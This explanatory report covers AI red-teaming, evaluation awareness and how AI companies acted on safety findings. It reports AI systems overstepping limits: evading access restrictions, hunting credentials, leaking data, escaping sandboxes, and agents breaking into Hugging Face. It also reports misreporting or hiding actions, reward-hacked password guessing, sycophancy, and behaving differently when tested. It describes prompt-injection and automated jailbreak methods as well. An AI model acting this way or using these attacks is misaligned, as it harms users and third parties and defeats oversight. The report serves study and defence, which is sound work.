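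AI developers have no agreed definition of harm either. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw red-teaming as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. The researchers concluded that the practitioners' ideas about risk led them to overlook who the user was, the situation and how a longer conversation developed.

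Widely used collections of test prompts define harm differently. HH-RLHF relies on which outputs people prefer, AdvBench on whether a model breaks its own safety rules, and HarmBench on a fixed list of categories such as violence and self-harm. Suppose a model explains to a locked-out tenant how to pick a lock. The answer may break the developer's rules, but most people might prefer it to a refusal, and it may not fit any category on the list. A judge model using one definition could therefore flag a case that a reviewer using another would dismiss.

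Definitions matter for totals as well as for single cases. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that made a model misbehave. Chouldechova and colleagues argued in 2025 that many comparisons of these rates are invalid because the tests behind them measure different things. For example, one team may try each attack once, while another tries each attack 100 times and counts a success if any attempt works. An attack that works on 1% of attempts would then have a 63% success rate in the second team's test, and would look far more dangerous than an attack that works on 20% of attempts in the first team's test.

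Developers can reduce these disputes by writing down in advance what counts as a failure, as Anthropic does for the 60 behaviors in its private audit, and showing that definition beside the flag. A reviewer who disagrees can then object to the definition once instead of arguing about it in every transcript. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend involving experts from the relevant field in defining harm and paying more attention to how people will use the model. Neither step will resolve every dispute, because some are about how much risk is acceptable, and someone with authority has to decide that.

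### When the scenario looks staged

Reviewers may also accept that a model behaved badly in a test but doubt that it would do so in real use. The people, files and emails that the auditor model invents are sometimes unconvincing, and a model that recognizes it is in a test may behave better than usual or play along with what looks like a story. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it.

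To make the scenarios in Petri 2.0 more realistic, the researchers distinguished between clues that the scenario needs and clues that come from careless staging. To test whether a model will leak confidential files, the auditor has to give it access to some, even though that may look suspicious. The auditor doesn't need a user who talks unlike anyone in a real office, or a tool that gives contradictory results.

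The update addresses careless staging in two ways. It adds a realism classifier, an AI model that checks each action before the auditor takes it and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible, so the tested model sees only the version that passes. People also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that implied nobody was watching, and making opportunities to misbehave appear later and less obviously.

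Anthropic tested both remedies on ten models. For Claude models, the median relative drop in evaluation awareness was 21.7% with the new seed instructions, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. Using both would therefore reduce a rate of 40% to about 21%. The scenarios became noticeably more convincing, but a reviewer could still reasonably ask whether the model recognized a particular one as a test.

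The researchers also tuned the scenarios to reduce only the test awareness that the model stated in its reasoning. They expect that unstated awareness also fell, but had no firm evidence of how much. This gap is important because a model that no longer mentions a test may still recognize it.

For most models, the rate of bad behavior was about the same with the remedies as without them. This is some evidence against dismissing every failure as playacting. If models misbehaved only because the scenarios looked fake, more realistic scenarios should have reduced the bad behavior. But several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read those transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it was now buried in ordinary material, which likely explains the drop. Someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken the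 drop for better behavior.

### Trusting a clean result

Believing that a model is safe because an audit found little is the opposite mistake, and nobody has to dismiss a warning to make it. The corresponding measure is the negative predictive value, or NPV, the share of unflagged cases that really are harmless:

NPV = harmless unflagged cases ÷ all unflagged cases

In the example of 10,000 transcripts, the judge model leaves 9,756 unflagged, and five of those contain a real failure, so its NPV is 99.95%. Because failures are rare, a judge model that never flagged anything would still have an NPV of 99.5%. Epic's revised sepsis model had an NPV of 97% to 99% at a threshold where it missed 40% of sepsis cases. A reviewer can't tell whether a clean result means anything without knowing what share of real failures the judge model catches, which the NPV does not measure.

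People can become more careful about clean results if they find out about misses. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students also saw a green light when the system detected no fault, and they could check that result too. They did so significantly more often when the green light was right 93% of the time than when it was right 98% of the time. But those students had practiced with feedback, and the researchers had told them how often the system missed a fault. Reviewers of an audit rarely hear about the failures in transcripts that nobody read. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that people who highly trust an automated system tend to depend on it more, so reviewers who have come to trust the judge model may rely on it even more.

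Evaluation awareness makes a clean result even harder to interpret because the transcripts may not represent how the model usually behaves. If the model behaves well only during tests, even a perfect judge model will find nothing. In April, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in about 29% of the transcripts in its main test suite for Claude Mythos Preview. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of the cases tested.

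These figures do not show that awareness tripled in eight months, because they come from different models and different organizations wrote the scenarios. Anthropic's suite covers a wide range of situations, including some that look like ordinary use, whereas the institute's figure comes from one test. The 96% also counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than concluding that it was. A careful model might consider this almost every time and still behave as it otherwise would.

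The difference between 29% and 96% would matter a great deal if awareness did change behavior. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. In an audit of 2,300 sessions, 29% awareness would leave about 16 dangerous sessions, compared with 23 if the model never suspected a test, and the developer would almost certainly still notice the problem. With 96% awareness, there would be about one, with a 40% chance of none.

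This is a pessimistic assumption, but even the 29% case may be less reassuring than it looks. The calculation treats suspicion as random, but suspicion is probably most common in scenarios that offer the model a chance to do something dramatic. The average over a whole suite could therefore combine a very low rate in routine conversations with a high rate in the few scenarios where a failure would matter most.

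A developer can at least check whether a scenario is capable of producing a failure. Anthropic suggests trying new seed instructions on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily when given the opportunity. If the older model also behaves well, the scenario may be too subtle or badly designed, and the developer can conclude little from the new model's good behavior. If only the older model misbehaves, the scenario works, but the developer still has to find out whether the new model is better behaved or only better at recognizing tests.

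## What happened to findings inside AI companies

A failure case can change a model even if no reviewer is convinced the failure is real. When software can check whether an attack worked, a developer can add every successful attack directly to the training data, and people only have to approve the resulting model. OpenAI and Google have both described doing this. Someone still has to read most other findings and decide what to do about them, and Anthropic's system cards describe some of those decisions.

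### An automatic repair loop at OpenAI

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, includes an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. An attacker can try to take control of the agent by hiding instructions in an email, web page or document that it will read (prompt injection). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company looks for such attacks and trains the agent to resist them.

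OpenAI first trained a language model to be the attacker through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection over several rounds before choosing a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over real ones.

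The company chose reinforcement learning partly because a serious attack can take the agent tens or hundreds of steps, and the result may not be clear until the end. In one example, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the request and resigned on the user's behalf.

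Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against its best automated attacks, giving priority to those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model.

OpenAI says a new class of attacks found by its automated red-teaming prompted this update, so in the strict sense the company acted on the findings. The loop also avoids much of what makes transcripts hard to act on, because an unwanted resignation is clearly a failure and the successful attacks go directly into training.

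OpenAI did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the update. It also did not say how many attacks it had found, how long the repair took, or whether the retrained agent became worse at ordinary tasks, for example by ignoring a legitimate request in a colleague's email. Automated red-teaming evidently changed the product, but outsiders cannot tell how much safer it became. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and still advised people to use the agent logged out of their accounts where possible.

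### Measured effects on Gemini

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published success rates for a similar effort. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of whether hidden instructions could make Gemini models send a user's private data to an attacker. In each test, the user asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar invitation that contains the attack, and private information, such as a passport number, appears elsewhere in the conversation. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses one of its tools to send that exact information to the attacker, which a program can check.

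The team had found its first successful attacks by hand, but could not keep up with the pace at which new models appeared. It then automated the search in three ways:

- Actor-Critic has one model write attacks and another suggest improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to comply.
- Beam Search adds random text to a plain malicious request and keeps whatever raises that likelihood.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) sees only Gemini's responses, and keeps revising the attempts that came closest.

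At least one of these methods found an attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 that worked in more than 70% of test conversations in every setting. Building a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues based many thousands more attacks on the successful ones. To get examples of good behavior for training, they added a warning to Gemini's instructions and kept the responses in which Gemini ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini 2.5 to respond that way and attacked it afresh. The table gives the success rate of each method's best attack when the target was a passport number.

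| Attack method | Email tool, included in training | Calendar tool, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%, so attacks succeeded less than half as often as before. Shi and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 47%, but the drop is 47 percentage points.

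An attacker can choose the most effective method, though. With the calendar tool, the average success rate across the three methods fell from 98% to 51% because the training made two of them much less effective. TAP's success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made the improvement smaller, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. They found that the training did not noticeably reduce the model's usefulness. A version of Gemini 2.5 with this training matched other leading models on a public leaderboard.

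In the worst case, a much simpler safeguard did more than the new training. When the researchers added a warning against revealing private information after the email or invitation, TAP's success rate with the calendar tool fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, which had none of the new training, the same warning had held the rate to 10.8%. As a replacement for training, a blanket warning has a drawback, because it can get in the way when a user wants the model to share private details with someone. Still, a developer that automatically sends every failure to the training team may overlook a simpler fix.

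### Repairing the cases or the cause

A model trained on known failures may learn to recognize those failures but keep the weakness that caused them. For instance, the Atlas agent could learn to distrust emails about resigning and still obey a calendar invitation that asks for a bank transfer.

Developers can check whether a repair works beyond the training examples by testing the model on material they kept out of training. Tests on new conversations show whether the model has merely memorized the old ones, and tests with a new tool show whether the repair carries over to another setting. Neither kind of test shows how the repaired model will fare against an attacker who studies it and adapts.

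Google's results show how large that last difference can be. Shi and colleagues first tested the retrained model with the old attacks, developed against Gemini 2.0, using 1,799 prompts and five tools that were not used in the attack training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They found the 94.6% weakness only when they let the attack methods adapt to Gemini 2.5, and they write that they would otherwise have overestimated the model's robustness.

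Anthropic found something similar in September. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, had trained an attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and ran it unchanged against newer ones. According to Anthropic, 9.3% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. This one succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5, reversing the models' ranking. With an extra safeguard that inspects incoming material for injections, the rates fell to 13% and 18%.

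Anthropic considers these tests much harsher than real attacks, because the attacker practiced on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cybersecurity risk, the software passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The tests unexpectedly showed that every successful attack by the stronger attacker went through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

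Training Fable 5.1 on those attacks would therefore have done little good, because a safeguard against one danger had made the system vulnerable to another. The filter does not choose requests at random, so the ones Fable 5.1 handled may also have been easier to resist. Either way, the 57% figure alone would have pointed the developer toward the wrong fix, because it did not show which model had answered.

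### A one-day review of Mythos Preview

Many failures are harder to check than a stolen passport number, and a person has to decide what they mean. The most detailed example comes from Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic reviewed for 24 hours before giving it to staff.

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let employees use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that the company worried the model could damage its systems. Anthropic gave access only to a small testing group and kept the model out of internal tools that would let it take actions. Specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including an enlarged automated audit, a version that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and a replay of a week of real coding requests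 from staff.

Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it refused. The reviewers found no sign that it was pursuing its own goals, but they found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. The reviewers recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff got access on February 24.

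Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. Early versions of the model got around access restrictions, looked for passwords and other credentials, made internal material public and shut down other people's work. In rare cases they appeared to hide what they had done. Anthropic believes the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks, but acknowledges it did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

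Anthropic later gave three reasons why the review had not caught the worst behavior:

- The auditor model has trouble faking very long working sessions, and the worst behaviors are rare.
- A small group of testers cannot reproduce the variety of work that the whole staff will give a model, but widening the group defeats the purpose of holding the model back.
- With only 24 hours, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures.

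Only the third of these would clearly improve with a longer deadline. More time would also allow more transcripts, but the auditor would still struggle to imitate an hours-long session on a computer connected to real systems. Anthropic still considered the exercise worthwhile and said it would repeat it. It plans to rehearse future reviews on earlier snapshots and to run more tests inside the software its employees use.

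Monitoring of the model's training had also given an earlier warning. It showed loosely similar shortcuts, which caused some concern, but Anthropic could not tell whether they would carry over to real work. Staff believed these cases were real but were unsure what they predicted, and that uncertainty can be as strong a reason to leave a decision unchanged as doubt about whether the cases are real.

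### What changed after the review

Anthropic adjusted the model's training at several points in response to the incidents. Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe, involved versions that predated some of the most effective changes. The company also added filters after it found through monitoring that the model was putting confidential information on web pages outsiders could reach. The final model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, and Anthropic urged its partners not to use it where such actions could cause hard-to-reverse damage.

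The drop in incidents is encouraging, but Anthropic's evidence on the rarest behavior, clear cover-ups, is limited. Its monitoring had found them in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and it found none by the final version. At a rate of one in a million, Anthropic would need to check about three million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Finding none in a smaller number would be weak evidence that the new training had worked.

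Anthropic also added the audit scenarios that continue real reckless sessions, but it acknowledges that a new model could score well on them and still behave just as badly in different situations. Google had the same problem with its old attacks, except that nobody can rerun several weeks of staff use on demand to get a fresh test.

Automated red-teaming was only partly responsible for the changes in training, because most of the incidents came to light while people were using the model under monitoring. One came from the automated audit, in which a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a restricted test computer. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, published details of how it had done so. The one-day review delayed internal use slightly, but Anthropic had scheduled it because of the model's growing capabilities. None of the failure cases the review produced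 appears to have changed the decision to go ahead.

Anthropic limited the public release of Mythos Preview largely because of the model's skill at exploiting software flaws, not because of the incidents. In the system card, the company called the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every measure it had. It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling catastrophic risks, had not required the restriction.

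### Repairs that came too late for the model

A developer may find the cause of a problem and still release the model that has it. Part of Mythos 5.1's training used practice tasks in which the model operated ordinary programs through a screen. Fairly early in training, Anthropic's researchers noticed that some tasks opened on a login page without giving the model a password. Training was rewarding the model for guessing a password or getting past the page some other way.

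The researchers built a new test from environments that had never had this flaw. Every Claude model they tried, including Mythos 5.1, guessed at login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic steps in about 20% of runs. The held-out test was useful because it showed that the behavior had spread beyond the tasks where the models learned it.

Anthropic then checked every environment in that part of the training. About half of them rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. The company removed these from future training runs until it could improve them, and added tasks that discourage cheating. It released Mythos 5.1 with the problem documented.

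The company had tested these environments before using them, but with older models that were not capable enough to find the shortcuts. It also had not rechecked old environments after improving its tests. The repair addresses the cause more directly than training on individual transcripts would, because it changes what the model is rewarded for. Only models trained afterward will show whether it works.

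Changing a model's instructions is faster than retraining it. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it found weaknesses, including in some areas of child safety. Anthropic reported that it had largely fixed them by updating the system prompt of its Claude.ai chat service, and that it was working on a training fix for future models. A new system prompt can reach every user of a chat service almost at once, but it does not protect people who use the same model through another company's product with different instructions.

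Sometimes a developer accepts a weakness that comes with a benefit. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. The tests did not include the additional safeguards in the finished product. Anthropic documented the result and released the model in September.

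### Findings that changed a risk rating

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts. The missed transcripts included evidence of a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unrecognized for about seven months.

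Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The company could run this larger search only because it knew what to look for, whereas auditors ordinarily have to notice failures that nobody has described yet.

That summer, one of Anthropic's outside testing partners made a similar discovery when it saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing without anyone noticing. The partner then fixed the flaw in the environment, which prevents this particular failure but doesn't change the model's behavior.

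Testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as they normally did for cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its assignment in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer provides internet access by default in these tests.

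Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. This exposes a serious weakness of "accept and document", since a flaw that seems tolerable in a simulation can do damage if the test system isn't properly isolated. It doesn't show that Anthropic had ignored the problem, or that more training would have prevented the incidents. Properly isolating the test computers would have stopped the three that Anthropic first disclosed, whatever the models tried to do.

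In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said the incidents had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Anthropic released several more models at the new level, so the higher rating did not by itself prevent release.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a finding came close to changing a risk rating unless they know what result would change it. In his review of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agrees that the misalignment risk is still "low" and thinks that Anthropic's judgments are good most of the time. But he objects that scores on biological risk keep rising without any clear statement of how high they would have to go to trigger a stricter category.

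### The decisions side by side

| Finding | Source | Decision | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class of attacks on the Atlas agent | OpenAI, December 2025 | Retrained the agent and strengthened safeguards | No success rates published |
| Hidden instructions made Gemini leak private data | Shi and colleagues, May 2025 | Trained the next model on automated attacks | Average success of the best attacks fell from 89% to 42%, but one attack still worked 94.6% of the time |
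| Reckless actions by early versions of Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026 | Changed training several times | Nearly all incidents involved earlier versions |
| Mythos Preview put confidential data within outsiders' reach | Anthropic, April 2026 | Added filters | No rate given for the period after the change |
| Weaknesses in child safety in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Changed the system prompt and left training for later | "Largely" resolved, according to Anthropic |
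| Unauthorized access during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic, September 2026 | Raised the risk rating | A rating records risk and does not reduce it |
| Training tasks rewarded guessing passwords | Anthropic, September 2026 | Released the model and removed the tasks from future training | None possible for the released model |
| Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often | Anthropic, September 2026 | Released the model with the weakness documented | Tests left out the finished product's safeguards |

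The first two rows show the clearest cases in which automated red-teaming led to a fix. In both, it was obvious what counted as a successful attack, and the developer already had a way to train against it. The other findings came mainly from monitoring of staff use, reviews of training, standard safety tests and outside evaluations.

Evidence that a repair worked is much scarcer than evidence that a company made one. Gemini is the only case in the table with success rates from before and after the repair, and the two models compared also differed in other ways. Measuring a problem better does not necessarily show whether a repair worked. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested seemed to influence a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little indication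 of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

No row shows a finding that delayed a public release. Such delays may be rare, or outsiders may just be unable to see them. Companies often announce a model on the day they release it, and outsiders who didn't know the original date can't tell whether the release was postponed by two weeks.

### Which cases companies publish

Everything in the table comes from the companies' own accounts, and the companies choose which cases to include. They have a reason to describe problems they have solved, as OpenAI did with Atlas. Anthropic's system cards also include flaws it has not fixed, which makes them more informative than a list of successes, but Anthropic still leaves things out.

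Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted action, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic did not name the organizations and gave less detail than usual, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without those details readers cannot check the company's judgment that the cases had little real-world impact.

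The September system card includes an unusual check on what Anthropic leaves out. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it to compare them with a nearly final draft of the alignment assessment. The model's response described the draft as accurate and "unusually candid", but included reservations about what it left out. Staff had grouped the incident in which Fable 5.1 read outside files with two related observations, which the draft mentioned only in general terms. The draft's list of the audit's blind spots also omitted some that staff had identified.

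Anthropic replied that it needed permission from third parties to describe the two observations and considered them less concerning than the incident it had published. The reviewer was hardly independent, since it was a model reviewing its own developer. Anthropic also wrote the model's instructions, which allowed commercially sensitive information to be left out. Even so, few companies let readers see this kind of disagreement about what to disclose.

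Because of this selection, nobody can use the published cases to estimate how often companies act on what they find. Eight documented decisions could come from ten serious findings or from several hundred. The cases do show that findings can lead to retraining, new safeguards and changes to future training, and that companies sometimes release a model with a known problem.

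## Who gains and who pays when a finding is acted on

The person who finds a serious failure in a model rarely bears the consequences of fixing it or of leaving it alone. If a developer delays a release to fix the failure, the product team misses its deadline and the company may lose customers to a competitor. If the developer releases the model without the fix, much of the harm may fall on users, or on outsiders who never agreed to take the risk. Managers who count only the company's own costs will therefore act on fewer findings than they would if the company had to pay for all the harm.

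The threshold for responding to an alarm, C ÷ (C + M), shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an unnecessary delay costs a developer $10 million (C), and releasing a model with a real failure does $190 million of harm (M). If the developer had to pay for all of that harm, it should delay whenever the failure has more than a 5% chance of being real. If it expects to pay only a tenth, M is $19 million and the threshold rises to 34%. For a failure with a 20% chance of being real, releasing the model would then be cheaper for the company but more expensive for society.

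Lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity can make a company pay for more of the harm its AI causes, but they can also discourage it from looking for failures or writing them down.

### What red-teamers say about their managers

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who carry out, manage or study red-teaming of generative AI. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the product, and four said it sometimes came just before public release. Acting on a finding at that stage can require expensive rework, as with the warnings about finished code that Facebook's programmers almost never acted on.

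One red-teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another had tested weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI, and generated reports of invented disasters. Managers first thought the fake reports might help promote the product on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The weakness was in the system's basic design, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

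In both cases the managers seem to have believed the findings. They objected to the burden of acting on them, so more convincing transcripts might have made them more uncomfortable without changing their decisions.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company put shareholders first because safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single out one company. It aimed to be "the second least" compliant. She thought the safest company would sacrifice its customers' experience. Companies that reason this way set their standard by their least compliant competitor, so if that competitor becomes more careless, they can too.

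Some organizations limited what red-teamers could find. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. A test like that can satisfy a regulator, but it will miss failures that involve none of the listed terms.

Red-teamers often had little standing. On one project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Someone in that position can report a failure but is unlikely to get a release postponed.

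Eleven of the 15 red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automated tools had high hopes for them but did not rely on them, because they found the existing tools inaccurate or poorly suited to their needs. One who did use AI had ChatGPT rewrite false news stories into many versions, to test how a model handled large amounts of misinformation. After his colleagues adopted the method, the red team took over leading the exercises from the defenders. Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools could help red-teamers get their findings accepted. That seems plausible where managers doubt that a failure is common, but less so in cases like the weather software, where nobody disputed the failure.

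These interviews can't show how common such pressure is. The researchers recruited people through social networks and asked them to recommend others, which tends to bring in people with similar experiences. More than half of the interviewees had been red-teaming for less than a year, and five were university researchers. The accounts of managers' motives come from people those managers overruled. Both stories about letting the defenders win come from employees of outside testing firms, whose managers also had a client to please. Developers of leading models may treat their own staff differently, so conclusions about those developers need separate evidence.

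### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had some warning before the release.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

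Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests on the update, had experienced staff talk to the model, and ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who had the update with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who had the update seemed to like it. Some of the staff testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

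OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

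The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. Many people enjoy flattery, at least at first, so a model can get better ratings by being sycophantic. User ratings had also helped train the update, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by a measure it had just trained the model to improve. If the company had relied less on the test result, the testers' doubts would have counted for more.

OpenAI's testers had given managers only a vague impression, which is hard to weigh against favorable numbers, especially when a delay has obvious drawbacks. An automated audit might have helped by running the same conversations on the old and new versions of the model and counting how often each agreed with a bad idea. Someone would still have had to think of testing for sycophancy. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part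 of its release process.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behavioral problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on testers' judgment even when A/B tests look good, which is when a company is most tempted to ignore testers' objections.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the California lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

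Months earlier, two employees had warned senior executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The New York Times saw the emails and first reported the story in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response to the warnings, according to the version of the article in Business Standard (2026).

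OpenAI also had more specific signs of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's own investigation, reports that in May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one using an improvised message board. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

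The employees' emails warned of a general weakness, and acting on them would have slowed many tests. The June alert concerned particular agents, and staff could have responded by stopping one evaluation. Neither warning was enough, which suggests that a lack of concrete evidence was not the only problem. But the people on call were judging unfamiliar behavior quickly, and there is no public evidence that a release date influenced them.

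Five people told journalists that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Those complaints were mainly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so they don't show how the company treats findings about its models, but they suggest that employees with a different kind of security concern ran into the same competing priority.

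OpenAI disputes that it is careless. According to Yang's (2026) summary of the Times article for the Chinese news site DoNews, a company spokesman said OpenAI takes every report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and responds immediately when outside researchers report flaws. He also said it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. In an article published by AsiaOne, a spokeswoman said OpenAI is among the world's most targeted organizations and invests heavily in its defenses.

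These warnings may have seemed less decisive at the time than they do in hindsight. Journalists and lawyers went looking for them because of the attack. Employees at a large company may raise dozens of concerns in a year, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other concerns executives set aside without harm resulting. The case therefore shows that OpenAI wrongly dismissed at least two warnings, but not that it generally dismisses good ones.

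### What OpenAI changed after the attack

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks.

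OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. It also delayed the release of Astra. This is an important exception, because none of the repairs described in the previous section came with a documented delay to a public release. However, it took both an attack and an alarming capability result to prompt these decisions.

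OpenAI also expected the new safeguards to cause an ongoing increase in computing needs, averaging 20% for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August, an executive also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, a person quoted by AsiaOne said.

Several new rules changed who can stop work or publish a finding:

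- When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it goes to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains.
- Any employee can flag a suspected case of misbehavior for public disclosure. Cases that are ready should appear within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*.
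- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any training run for a leading model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system is safe.

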